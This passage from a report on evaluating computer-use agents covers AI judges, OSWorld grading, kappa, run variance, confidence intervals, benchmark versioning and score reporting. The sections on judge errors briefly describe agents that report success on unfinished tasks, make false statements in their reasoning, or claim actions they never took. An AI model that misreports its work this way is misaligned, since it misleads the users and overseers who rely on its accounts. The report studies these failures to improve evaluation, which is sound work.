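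0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86

of them. Kappa is the agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most that was possible:

kappa = (0.91 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86) = 0.36

A program that marks every attempt as failed gets a kappa of 0. If half the attempts had succeeded and the judge had passed half of all attempts, 91% agreement would give a kappa of 0.82.

The same thing happens with real agents. Cui and colleagues tested a simple judge that receives only the task and the final screenshot. It matched human labels on 73.8% of attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 79.8% of attempts by the much weaker UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Despite the higher agreement on UI-TARS, the judge recognized only 52.9% of that agent's successes, compared with 72.8% of Claude's. Kappa, calculated from the published rates, is just under 0.5 for both agents.

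A low kappa can also come from a difficult sample. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, each AI model agreed with each group of people on 76.0% to 81.7% of the attempts both had labelled, but kappa was only 0.19 to 0.32. The sample consisted mostly of attempts on which the two models had disagreed.

### Reading the record or inspecting the machine

Most judges only read the trajectory, which may not show what a saved file contains. Cui and colleagues built a judge called VAGEN that can also use the machine after the agent has stopped.

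VAGEN starts with the evidence that is easiest to check, the final screenshot and a summary of what the agent did. If that doesn't show whether the agent succeeded, it looks at earlier screenshots, and if those aren't enough, it runs commands or operates the programs itself. For example, to check whether an agent bought a book, it can open the shop's order page, which is much easier than making the purchase.

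The researchers compared VAGEN with other judges on OSWorld-Verified. All of them used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model, and people supplied the correct labels:

| What the judge uses | Accuracy on Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts | Accuracy on UI-TARS's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Final screenshot | 73.8% | 79.8% |
| Final screenshot and all actions | 79.8% | 82.2% |
| Last 15 screenshots | 83.7% | 86.7% |
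| Last 15 screenshots and all actions | 84.7% | 85.3% |
| Mainly the live machine | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| The record first, then the live machine (VAGEN) | 92.9% | 93.4% |

The judges that inspect the machine do best, and VAGEN's lead over the judge that relies mainly on this inspection suggests that the record of the agent's run is useful too. Adding the agent's own text to the 15 screenshots helped slightly when the agent was Claude but hurt slightly when it was UI-TARS. Cui and colleagues attribute the difference to false statements in the reasoning of UI-TARS, the weaker agent. VAGEN's summary includes only what the agent observed and did, not its plans.

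In the first column, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged its own attempts, which could have made it lenient, but VAGEN was just as accurate on the other agent.

Inspection is slower. VAGEN averaged 17.4 steps per attempt, compared with 28.5 for the agent that did the work, and the machine has to stay running in its final state. The judge can also damage the evidence, for example by saving a file while looking at it. When the researchers ran several checks on the same machine, they restricted the judge to actions that would not alter the evidence.

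### Too ready to believe the agent

*OSReward* is the broadest test of judges that read the record of an attempt. Its 1,019 attempts come from websites, Android, Ubuntu and Windows, and people labelled 440 as successes and 579 as failures. Three annotators labelled each attempt independently. They all agreed on 75%, and senior reviewers discussed the rest. The work took about 800 hours, which shows why researchers want an automatic judge.

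Some of the results:

| Judge | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Accuracy on the hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 73.0% | 92.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.0% | 96.8% | 69.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 99.8% | 46.3% | 31.1% |

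Most judges are lenient. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly every success but also more than half of the failures. GPT-5.2 is one of the few that tend to be strict.

The hard set contains 284 attempts, 70% of which are failures. The annotators had disagreed on most of the 284. The best judge's accuracy is 69.7%, exactly what a program would get if it marked every attempt as a failure. Accuracy is misleading here as well, because Claude Opus 4.8 found 70% of the successes and the program would find none. Claude's kappa is about 0.36, compared with 0 for the program.

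The researchers sorted the wrong verdicts into six types. The examples here are illustrations:

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrongly accepted** | | |
| Task incomplete | The agent stops short, and the judge believes its claim to have finished | The agent fills in a claim, never submits it and reports success |
| Wrong action | The agent changes the wrong thing, but the record looks plausible | It edits last year's budget file |
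| Error suppressed | Something fails midway and leaves no trace at the end | One of ten photos doesn't upload |
| **Wrongly rejected** | | |
| Strict on path | The judge penalizes an unexpected method | The agent changes a setting with a typed command |
| Strict on deviation | The judge treats detours as failure | The agent opens three wrong menus first |
| Ambiguous completion | The final screen doesn't confirm the result | The agent saves a file but never reopens it |

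Every judge's most common error is accepting an incomplete task, which accounts for two thirds of all errors. Overall, judges wrongly accept attempts three times as often as they wrongly reject them. For the strongest judges, the ratio is about two to one. In one case, the agent had to run `git status`, and several judges passed the attempt even though no screenshot shows the command or its output.

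One experiment helps explain this. Removing the agent's reasoning and actions from the judges' input lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts, while using three screenshots instead of five changed accuracy by less than half a point. The judges therefore rely heavily on the agent's account, even though their prompt says it may be wrong. An agent that wrongly believes it has finished will usually describe the attempt as a success.

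Using more computation improves the judges only a little. Letting the judge reason for longer added 2.8 points for the weakest judge tested and 0.4 for the strongest. A majority vote of the best three judges gained about one point over the best single judge, because strong judges tend to misjudge the same attempts. Training helped more for OS-Shepherd-9B, a small model trained on nearly 100,000 judgments selected for agreement among strong judges. It caught 86.0% of failures, up from 59.9% before training, but the share of successes it accepted fell from 98.9% to 86.6%.

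The small model's main advantage is its price, which matters a lot for training agents but little for testing them. GPT-5.5 cost about $45 to judge all 1,019 attempts. At that rate, judging one run of OSWorld's 361 tasks would cost about $16, so people running a benchmark have little reason to use a cheaper judge.

*OSReward* also compared eight judges with OSWorld's own scripted graders. In 88% of the disagreements, the judge passed an attempt that the script had failed. Agreement fell from 76% to 57% once attempts ran past 16 steps. The paper treats these results as more evidence of leniency, which is plausible for long attempts because five screenshots can't show everything the agent did. But scripts also make mistakes, as the paper acknowledges, so some of the disputed attempts must be correct work that the scripts rejected. Without human labels for these attempts, we can't treat the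 88% as a rate of judge error.

### A judge that errs on the strict side

The Universal Verifier makes the opposite mistake. Rosset and colleagues compared it with the judges from WebVoyager and WebJudge on two sets of web tasks. Their own experts labelled 140 attempts, and annotators from an outside company, Browserbase, labelled 106.

| Judge and model | Kappa, 140 attempts | Failures passed | Successes failed | Kappa, 106 attempts | Failures passed | Successes failed |
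|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 24% | 0.13 | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 44% | 0.36 | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 33% | 0.26 | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 57% | 0.31 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 32% | 0.58 | 8% | 31% |

When all three judges run on GPT-5.2, the Universal Verifier has a clearly higher kappa than the two older ones, so its design matters as well as its model. Giving the older judges a newer model mostly made them stricter. On the outside set, the verifier's kappa was 0.58, about the same as the 0.53 to 0.57 between people.

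The 106 outside attempts are the better test of the verifier, because the team developed it by measuring it repeatedly on the other 140. The published rates imply that only about 17 of the 106 attempts succeeded, so marking every attempt as a failure would be about 84% accurate, compared with the verifier's 88%. They also imply that the verifier passed about 19 attempts, of which about 7 were failures. Because failures were so common, wrongly passing 8% of them would be enough to make more than a third of the passes wrong.

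After the annotators had given their verdicts, the researchers showed them the verifier's reasoning. The annotators then changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. People miss things in long recordings, so many of these changes were probably corrections. But a detailed argument can also persuade someone who was right, and the study can't separate these two kinds of change.

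The choice of judge can affect a score more than the choice of agent. On the WebVoyager benchmark, an agent based on GPT-5 scored 90.6% with the original judge and 71.0% when the Universal Verifier graded the same attempts. A smaller agent, Fara-7B, scored 74.6% with the original judge and 37.9% with the verifier. The true figures probably lie in between, because the original judge passes many failed attempts and the verifier rejects about a third of successful ones.

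### How much the screenshots matter

Dong and colleagues had two AI models judge 150 recorded failures with and without screenshots. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of GPT-5.5's verdicts and 13 of Claude Sonnet's. GPT-5.5 found 8 false negatives instead of 14, and Claude Sonnet found 6 instead of 10. The two models also agreed less, with kappa falling from 0.71 to 0.60.

The number of changed verdicts, 12 or 13 out of 150 (8% to 9%), is weak evidence by itself, because *OSReward* found that 6% to 9% of judges' verdicts change when they are given the same evidence again with some randomness in their output. The drop in false negatives is more convincing, because both models are less likely to shift so far in the same direction by chance. To overturn a recorded failure, a judge needs evidence that the result was right, and that evidence is often on the screen.

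This is consistent with the finding that the number of screenshots barely matters, because the *OSReward* judges always had at least one, whereas Dong and colleagues removed all screenshots.

### Judging one requirement at a time

In OSWorld 2.0, model judges determine only 11.53% of the total score and never more than half of any task's score. The judge answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an edited image meets a particular visual requirement, rather than rating the work as a whole. Before accepting a judge's prompt, the team tests it on correct results and on wrong results that look similar.

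For a separate validation, the team took 20 tasks and prepared three states of the finished or unfinished work for each, some from real attempts and some made by hand. Four judge configurations then decided the checkpoints that people had already labelled:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Agreement weighted by points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | 94.9% | 93.6% |
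| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 98.6% |

These figures are higher than any in *OSReward*, probably because answering a narrow question about one result is easier than deciding whether a long attempt succeeded. The judges did better on text than on images. *OSWorld 2.0* reports neither kappa nor the share of checkpoints that people marked as met, so it's unclear how much agreement a judge could get by always giving the more common answer.

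Judge errors can't change the partial score much. If a judge got 7% of its share of the points wrong, all in the same direction, the score would move by 0.8 points (0.07 × 11.53). Binary completion is more sensitive to judge errors. An agent that did everything right on a task with three model-judged checkpoints would have about a 20% chance (1 − 0.93³) of being marked as failing because of a judge error, or 4% with the best judge.

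### Scripts and judges on the same attempts

A fair comparison of scripts and an AI judge needs people to check both on the same attempts. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) did this in *Back to Basics* for MiniWeb, a benchmark of 369 tasks on 65 simulated websites. The scripts read the sites' logs of the agent's browser requests. The judge received the same logs, plus screenshots and a rubric.

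The team first tested the scripts and the judge on 183 human demonstrations and two spoiled versions of each, one cut off before the last required step and one in which nothing happened. The scripts got 98.9% of these cases right and the judge 98.2%. People then checked 120 real attempts by agents. On those, the judge was right 92.2% of the time (kappa 0.84) and the scripts 88.9% (kappa 0.77), while two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.86.

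The judge's lead of 3.3 points is too small to mean much, since it amounts to about four attempts out of 120. The drop from the prepared cases to the real ones is more informative. Both graders were almost perfect on the spoiled demonstrations but made several times as many mistakes on agents' real attempts, so tests with prepared results are necessary but give too favourable a picture. MiniWeb's sites also keep complete logs, which desktop programs usually don't.

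The study by Cui and colleagues allows a similar comparison on OSWorld itself. The scripts were right on 90.6% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts, and their only mistakes were the 34 false negatives. VAGEN was right on 92.9%, with about 14 false positives and 11 false negatives. These mistakes nearly cancel out, so VAGEN would have given the agent a score of about 66%, close to the corrected 65%, while the scripts gave it 55.9%.

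That result needs some caution, because the published rates imply that VAGEN passed all 34 attempts that the scripts had wrongly failed. Weaker judges in the same study passed between about 23 and 30 of them. VAGEN may really be that good at spotting correct work, but its full agreement with the annotators on these attempts also adds to the doubt about whether they had seen its verdicts.

### When a model writes the grader

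A model can write a program to judge attempts instead of judging each one itself. The program gives the same verdict on the same attempt every time and costs almost nothing to run. Zhang and colleagues tested this with Veritas, which gives a coding agent the task and its starting environment but no correct solution.

Veritas adds a list of the evidence the grader will be able to read, a library of rules that tasks leave unstated, and general advice, such as accepting a correct result in any form. It also tells the grader to trust the recorded state over the agent's words, because an agent can claim to have cancelled a booking without doing so.

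Agreement with the official graders varied widely by task. Kappa was 0.79 on customer service tasks, 0.72 on software bugs, 0.55 on scientific command-line tasks and 0.47 on Terminal-Bench. These figures count a missing verdict as wrong, which affects them because some coding agents often failed to deliver a working grader.

The graders that did work were mostly too strict, whereas most model judges are too lenient. This is probably because the model has to imagine a correct result before anyone has produced one, and then checks for details the task left open. On one Terminal-Bench task, graders written with other tools checked for a guessed exact answer and rejected the official solution. More information can make this worse. When the team removed the general advice but kept the evidence list and the rules, kappa on the customer service tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.25, because the model added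 checks that correct work didn't meet.

None of these benchmarks involves operating a screen, so the figures may not apply to desktop tasks. But strictness would be a serious problem there too, since desktop tasks can usually be completed in many ways, with many acceptable output files.

A model can also design a judge. Rosset and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite the Universal Verifier's prompts from general principles alone. In about a day it reached a kappa of about 0.55, compared with about 0.7 for a human expert who worked for three weeks. When it started from the expert's prompts instead, it improved on them. It was good at small adjustments but missed larger structural changes, so such a model works best for refining a design that a person has already made.

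### Choosing a script, a judge or both

A script is the better choice when the right outcome is a definite value in a file, a setting or a database. Its mistakes are at least consistent, whereas an AI judge may score the same attempt differently on a second run.

Using an AI model as the judge makes sense for appearance, tone and other qualities that no script can measure. The judge should be given narrow questions and access to the finished file or the machine, not just the agent's description of its work. Benchmark makers should test it against human labels on real attempts and publish how often it passes failed attempts and how often it fails successful ones. Accuracy alone can be misleading, because a judge that fails nearly every attempt can still be highly accurate when most attempts are failures.

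Many tasks need both a script and a model judge. For an email, a script can check the recipient, the attachment and the amount, so the judge only has to decide whether the tone is suitable. This keeps the judge's influence small, as in OSWorld 2.0.

Running a judge alongside the scripts also helps on tasks that scripts can grade, but simply combining the two verdicts gives inaccurate scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have scored about 53% if it had needed a pass from both OSWorld's scripts and VAGEN, and about 70% if either pass had been enough, compared with a corrected score of 65%.

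It is better to have people check the attempts on which the scripts and VAGEN disagree. There were about 61 of these among the 361 attempts, and they included nearly every known mistake by the scripts. Reviewing them would take about a sixth of the work of reviewing everything. People should also check a random sample of the attempts on which the two graders agree, because both can pass an attempt that damaged something neither checked.

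## Running the benchmark and reporting the score

Even with sound graders, one model can get quite different scores on the same benchmark. Testers choose the benchmark version, machine, scaffold and step budget, and usually run each task once. To compare two scores, readers need to know those choices and how much of each score could be luck.

### Settings that change the score

XLANG Lab keeps a workbook of OSWorld results that it has verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy updated on 7 August 2026, includes several models tested in more than one way:

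| What changed | Model | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Step budget of 15, 50 or 100 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9%, 58.1%, 62.9% |
| Step budget of 15, 50 or 100 | o3 | 9.1%, 17.2%, 23.0% |
| Scaffold (four of them, 100 steps each) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.0% to 76.3% |
| Scaffold and a tool for running code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% without, 81.5% with |
| One attempt per task, or the best of ten | GPT-5 in the Agent S3 scaffold | 62.6%, 69.9% |

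A larger step budget usually helps up to a point. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5's score hardly changed between 150 and 500 steps. Claude Sonnet 4 scored lower on OSWorld with 100 steps (41.4%) than with 50 (43.9%), but the drop is more likely due to chance than to the extra steps.

The last row of the table compares two different measurements. In the second, the scaffold attempts each task ten times and picks one attempt to submit. That is a legitimate way to build an agent, but it costs about ten times as much, and a user who runs the agent once should expect the lower score.

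Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it replies, can raise or lower a score. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine agent benchmarks and found that higher effort lowered accuracy in most cases. OSWorld wasn't among the nine, so the result may not hold for desktop tasks, but it is a reason to report the effort setting. Screen resolution also belongs in the report, because Zhao and colleagues found that smaller screenshots helped one model and hurt another.

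A model's name may not be enough to identify the version tested. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice while keeping the same API endpoint. Services that resell access to a model may also supply a compressed version under the usual name. Testers should therefore report the exact model version, the provider and the dates of the run.

Cost varies even more than scores do. These figures come from *OSWorld 2.0*, and the last two columns follow from them:

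| Model | Cost per task | Cost of all 108 tasks | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched actions | $72.40 | $7,800 | $350 |
| GPT-5.5 | $25.50 | $2,750 | $200 |
| MiniMax M3 | $2.40 | $260 | $50 |

MiniMax M3 completes under 5% of the tasks, so its low cost per completed task is useful only to someone who can tell which attempts succeeded. The benchmark can also be expensive to run, which is why so few people repeat it. Five runs of Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about $39,000.

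### Which tasks the score covers

Testers can configure OSWorld's eight Google Drive tasks by hand or leave them out, and XLANG Lab accepts both. The choice can move a score by up to about two points. An agent that passes 86% of the other 361 tasks would score 84.1% on the full set if it failed all eight.

Inspect Evals, the version for the UK government's Inspect software, leaves out much more, supporting only 246 of the 369 tasks. Its Docker container has no Chrome, which rules out the browser tasks, and the email tasks contain invalid login details that cause error windows to pop up. By default, it also skips tasks that need a network connection and stops each attempt after 75 messages. If every action takes one message from the model and one in return, that allows fewer than 40 actions. Scores from this version are useful for comparing models tested the same way, but they shouldn't be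 compared with scores on the OSWorld leaderboard.

The machine image can also affect grading. Some OSWorld graders look for a command in the terminal's history file. Until April 2026, the Inspect container didn't save each command to that file as the agent ran it, so an agent could type the right command and still fail.

### One comparison with six differences

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a scaffold that divides long tasks into rounds. In each round, a manager chooses the next piece of work, an executor carries it out and an auditor inspects the machine to check that the work was done. Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus filled all three roles. With this scaffold, the model completed nine OSWorld 2.0 tasks (8.3%), compared with three (2.8%) in the benchmark team's own run.

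Both results use the same release and the same 108 tasks, but many other settings differ:

| Setting | Benchmark team's run | LongHorizon-Harness run |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Mouse and keyboard | Mouse, keyboard and a command line |
| Reasoning | Off | On, at maximum effort |
| Longest reply | About 16,000 tokens | About 65,000 tokens |
| Limit on work | 500 steps | 25 rounds, each with up to 30 minutes for the executor and 5 minutes each for the manager and the auditor |
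| Machines | Amazon's cloud | Docker containers |
| Judge and simulated user | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.7-Plus |

The agent's own model therefore judged part of its work. That can't explain the whole improvement, because the partial score rose by 13.7 points, from 21.5% to 35.2%, and model judges control only 11.53% of the points. But these two runs can't separate the effect of the rounds from that of the command line or the extra reasoning. WeaveBench, a benchmark that mixes screen and terminal work, provides better evidence for the scaffold. Ma and colleagues ran Qwen 3.7-Plus on it themselves, and the pass rate was 51.8% without the three roles and 80.7% with them.

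### How uncertain one score is

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the work people might ask for, and a different sample of similar tasks would give a somewhat different score. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With 86% on 361 tasks, this gives

1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 / 361) = 0.036

The score is therefore uncertain by about 3.6 points either way, from 82.4% to 89.6%.

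This formula works badly when an agent passes very few tasks. For the three tasks out of 108 that Qwen 3.7-Plus completed, it gives a range from −0.3% to 5.9%, and no agent can complete fewer than zero tasks. The Wilson interval avoids this. Its limits are the true success rates that would make the observed score just barely plausible:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

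For Qwen's three tasks, it gives 1% to 8%. For the best result in *OSWorld 2.0*, 20.6%, it gives about 14% to 29%. (No whole number of tasks out of 108 gives 20.6%, but 22 out of 107 does. One task may have gone unscored, as happened in a run of Claude Opus 4.7.)

Both formulas assume that tasks are independent and randomly sampled. OSWorld uses deliberately chosen tasks, some of which closely resemble each other, so the real uncertainty about performance on computer work in general is probably larger.

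### Comparing two agents task by task

Suppose agent A passes 311 of the 361 tasks and agent B passes 301, a lead of 2.8 percentage points. If each agent had been tested on a separate set of tasks, the margin of error on that difference would be about 5.2 points, and the lead would be weak evidence that A is better.

But they faced the same tasks. Most are easy enough for both agents or too hard for both, and such tasks don't help to separate them. What matters is how many tasks only A passed (*b*) and how many only B passed (*c*). The difference in scores is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and its 95% margin is about

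1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

| Tasks only A passed | Tasks only B passed | A's lead | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5 | 2.8 points | 0.4 to 5.2 |
| 40 | 30 | 2.8 points | −1.8 to 7.3 |

Both rows have the same overall scores. A is probably better in the first row, but in the second the agents succeed at different tasks and either could be better overall, so the task-by-task results are needed to determine which one is.

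Ma and colleagues published results for Claude Opus 4.7 on 34 of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks. The model completed 7 (20.6%) with the standard setup and 12 (35.3%) with their scaffold. The abstract gives 20.0% and 34.3%, which match the same counts out of 35. The model completed four tasks with both setups, eight only with the scaffold and three only with the standard setup. If the two setups were equally good, the 11 tasks completed with only one of them would split at least as unevenly as eight to three about 23% of the time.

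Partial scores rose by 11 points on average, but this is inconclusive too, because the 95% range runs from about −5 to 27. Two tasks fell from full marks to zero, and another rose from zero to full marks. The 34 tasks are also easier than the rest, since Opus 4.7 completed only 13.9% of the whole benchmark with the standard setup. The scaffold may well help, but this subset is too small to establish it.

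More benchmarks now publish the data for this kind of comparison. Stanford's AIMS Lab has released 1,835 task results for eight models on OSWorld 2.0, under 21 combinations of settings. The lab's OSWorld page covers 67 agents on all 369 original tasks.

### Running the same test again

An agent may pass a task in one run and fail it in the next, even with the same settings. Models generate text partly at random, programs load at slightly different speeds, and an early difference can change the rest of a long attempt. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another.

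The overall score can stay the same even when the outcomes of individual tasks change between runs. *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark of how agents handle individual parts of an interface, ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 tasks. It scored 52.5% both times, but 48 tasks (17.3%) had different outcomes, with 24 passing only in the first run and 24 only in the second.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) repeated OSWorld tasks to find out why agents are inconsistent. It found that reliability depends on both how clearly the task is specified and how much the agent's approach varies. This fits the presentation task about aligning a text box, where an agent unsure what "align" means might move the text in one run and the box in the next.

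Few published scores take this variation into account. Most entries in Yutori's copy of the leaderboard come from a single run, so their listed standard deviation of 0.0 is not evidence of consistency. One exception is Agent S3 with GPT-5, whose ten runs have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With that much variation, two single runs of the same agent would typically differ by one or two points and occasionally by four. Chance alone could explain why the run of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Cui and colleagues reviewed scored 55.9% with 50 steps, while the leaderboard lists 58.1% for the same model and step limit.

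The largest study of repeated runs, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), covers programming. It collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers picked. Scores still varied when the models were set to choose their most likely output each time. The paper recommends working out in advance how many runs a comparison needs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, testers would need about four runs of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting a real three-point difference on a fixed set of tasks, and about nine for a two-point difference.

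Testers also have to report every run. If they made ten runs with that standard deviation and published only the best, the published score would be about 2.3 points too high on average.

Repeated runs can measure reliability as well. Two common measures are pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all of them do. Suppose one agent always passes the same 60% of tasks, and another has a 60% chance on every task. Both score 60% on average. Over three attempts, the first still scores 60% on both measures, while the second has a pass@3 of 94% and a pass^3 of 22%. A user who can check the work and try again might prefer the second agent, while someone who leaves the agent unattended would want the first.

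### What more runs can and can't fix

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) argues for keeping variation in an agent's behaviour separate from uncertainty in the benchmark's estimate. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes measuring the split with the intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in results that comes from differences between tasks:

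intraclass correlation = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance between runs)

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran 87 agent tasks with a Claude Sonnet model and found a variance of 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs, which gives 0.78. If the same values held for a benchmark of 361 tasks, the margin would depend on the question:

| Runs of each task | Margin for these exact tasks | Margin for similar tasks in general |
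|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 5 | 0.9 points | 4.0 points |
| 20 | 0.5 points | 3.9 points |

Repeating the test is a good way to find out whether an agent improved on this benchmark, but it does little to show how the agent would do on other work. Measuring that requires testing the agent on more tasks.

Running the benchmark more times or adding more tasks of the same quality will not remove grader errors, such as the car rental grader's noon requirement. Only checking the graders' verdicts would reveal them.

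### Repairing a benchmark that people are using

A score can also rise because the test changed. Epoch AI found that the instructions for about 10% of OSWorld's tasks, roughly 36, changed after the Verified release. If the edits let an agent pass nine tasks that it used to fail, its score would rise by 2.5 points without any improvement in the agent. Epoch AI considers such continual editing highly unusual for a benchmark that isn't designed to change, and argues that it makes comparisons over time less meaningful. Comparison is harder still because even recent papers often write "OSWorld" without saying which version they used.

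XLANG Lab argues for repairing the benchmark because it was already changing. Changes to websites broke tasks, and some users fixed or altered tasks in their own copies without telling anyone, so results that appeared to come from the same benchmark came from different versions of it. Leaving known faults in place would also keep penalising agents for correct work.

Both arguments are right, and numbered releases resolve most of Epoch AI's objection. A maintainer can repair the benchmark as long as people report the release used for each score and don't compare scores across releases. Running a few agents on both the old and the new release would show how much the repairs alone changed the scores.

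Inspect Evals shows how easily a version can go unrecorded. Its developers originally designed it to pick up improvements to OSWorld's code automatically, so two people who installed it in different months could get different tests. In March 2026, the developers tied it to one version of that code.

*OSWorld 2.0* builds this into the benchmark. Each official release has a manifest, a short file that identifies everything the score depends on:

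- the version of the task files
- the version of the private websites
- the version of the software that runs the test
- a hash of the tasks, a code that changes if anyone edits them
- the Ubuntu image for each cloud or virtual machine provider

The maintainers never edit a published release. To correct a task, they create a new release with its own manifest. Each run records its release, provider and image, and whether the result has been verified. This information separates official results from ones that developers produced while testing changes.

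A manifest can't freeze everything. Agents can still search the open web, and the judge and simulated user are commercial models that their owner could change or withdraw. A manifest also helps only if people report which release they used. Steel.dev, a company that tracks benchmark results, warns that mixing releases is the main pitfall in comparing OSWorld 2.0 scores, and that the scores also come from runs with different step budgets and graders.

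### Who ran the test

Developers can run OSWorld themselves and publish the score. Steel.dev lists a score that Xiaomi reported for one of its MiMo models without stating the step budget, the number of runs or the scaffold. The score may be accurate, but without those details nobody can reproduce it or compare it fairly with other scores.

Developers who want a place on the verified leaderboard arrange for XLANG Lab to run their agent. They have to supply the agent's code, write a report on how the agent works and let the lab publish the code, though they can keep access to the model private. Institutions that the lab trusts can instead run the test themselves and share their monitoring data and trajectories. The lab publishes the trajectories of verified results, so outsiders can look for wrong verdicts.

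Verification makes it much harder to alter tasks or choose a lucky run, but the lab uses the same graders as everyone else, so verification doesn't mean that anyone checked the individual verdicts. The leaderboard lists each entry's date, step budget, number of runs and use of code, but has no columns for reasoning effort, cost or the exact version of the tasks.

Charts published elsewhere may not be independent evidence of a score. For example, Epoch AI takes its OSWorld 2.0 results from the public leaderboard, so agreement between the two does not confirm the scores.

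### A model report entry

The entry below is for an imaginary agent on OSWorld-Verified, with invented results. It would take up less than a page in a paper.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | OSWorld-Verified, with the exact code version and download date |
| Tasks | 361 of 369; the eight Google Drive tasks excluded |
| Machine | Official Ubuntu image on Amazon's cloud, with the machine type and region |
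| Dates | 3 to 9 November 2026 |
| Model | Full version name, through the developer's own service |
| Scaffold | Name and version, with public code; the model sees the last three screenshots |
| Screen | 1920 × 1080, reduced to 1280 × 720 for the model |
| Step budget | 100 steps, one action per step |
| Reasoning | High effort, up to 16,000 tokens per reply |
| Tools | Mouse and keyboard; no separate code tool, but the agent can open a terminal |
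| Attempts | One per task in each run; five runs, all reported |
| Grader | Official scripts, unchanged; no model judge |
| Training | No OSWorld tasks or graders in the training data |
| Score | 84.0% on average; single runs 82.8%, 83.4%, 84.2%, 84.5% and 85.3% |
| Uncertainty | Standard deviation between runs 1.0 point; 95% range for similar tasks about 81% to 87% |
| Verdicts checked | All 57 failures in the third run: 47 genuine, 8 false negatives, 2 broken tasks; 130 of its passes: none wrong |
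| Cost | $1.10 per task, about $400 per run |
| Records | Task-by-task results, trajectories and final files published |

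## Reading a published score

The best published score on OSWorld rose from 12.24% in April 2024 to 90.2% in August 2026. Agents improved a lot, but the tasks, graders, scaffolds and step budgets also changed. A reader therefore has to check whether two scores come from the same test before comparing them.

### From 12% to 90%

| Date | Agent | Score | Version and settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Best agent in the original paper | 12.24% | Original OSWorld, 369 tasks, 15 steps |
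| July 2025 | Best system at the Verified release | 60.76% | OSWorld-Verified |
| By June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | OSWorld-Verified, reported by OpenAI |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | OSWorld-Verified, reported by Anthropic |
| 1 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% | OSWorld-Verified, one run, 100 steps |
| August 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent | 90.2% | OSWorld-Verified, top of the full leaderboard |

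The July 2025 figure comes from XLANG Lab, the two developers' figures from a table in R&D World (2026), and the August results from Yutori's copy of the official leaderboard. The first row isn't comparable with the others because, between 2024 and 2025, the maintainers repaired the benchmark and testers began to allow many more steps. The extra steps alone raised the score of OpenAI's o3 by 14 points.

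The other rows are roughly comparable, but differences of a few points mean little. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic first reported 79.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, then 85.4% after revising its scaffold. That 5.8-point change, with no new model, is more than twice the gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's own figure for Fable 5 is 85.0%, one point below the leaderboard's, a difference well within the usual variation between runs. Alibaba reports 86.1% for Qwen3.8-Max. The range from 85.0% to 86.1% amounts to about four tasks.

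Developers have since moved to OSWorld 2.0, the harder benchmark. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and the model's computer-use results table includes a newer edition of OSWorld 2.0 but leaves out OSWorld-Verified. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra also uses OSWorld 2.0.

### The human baseline

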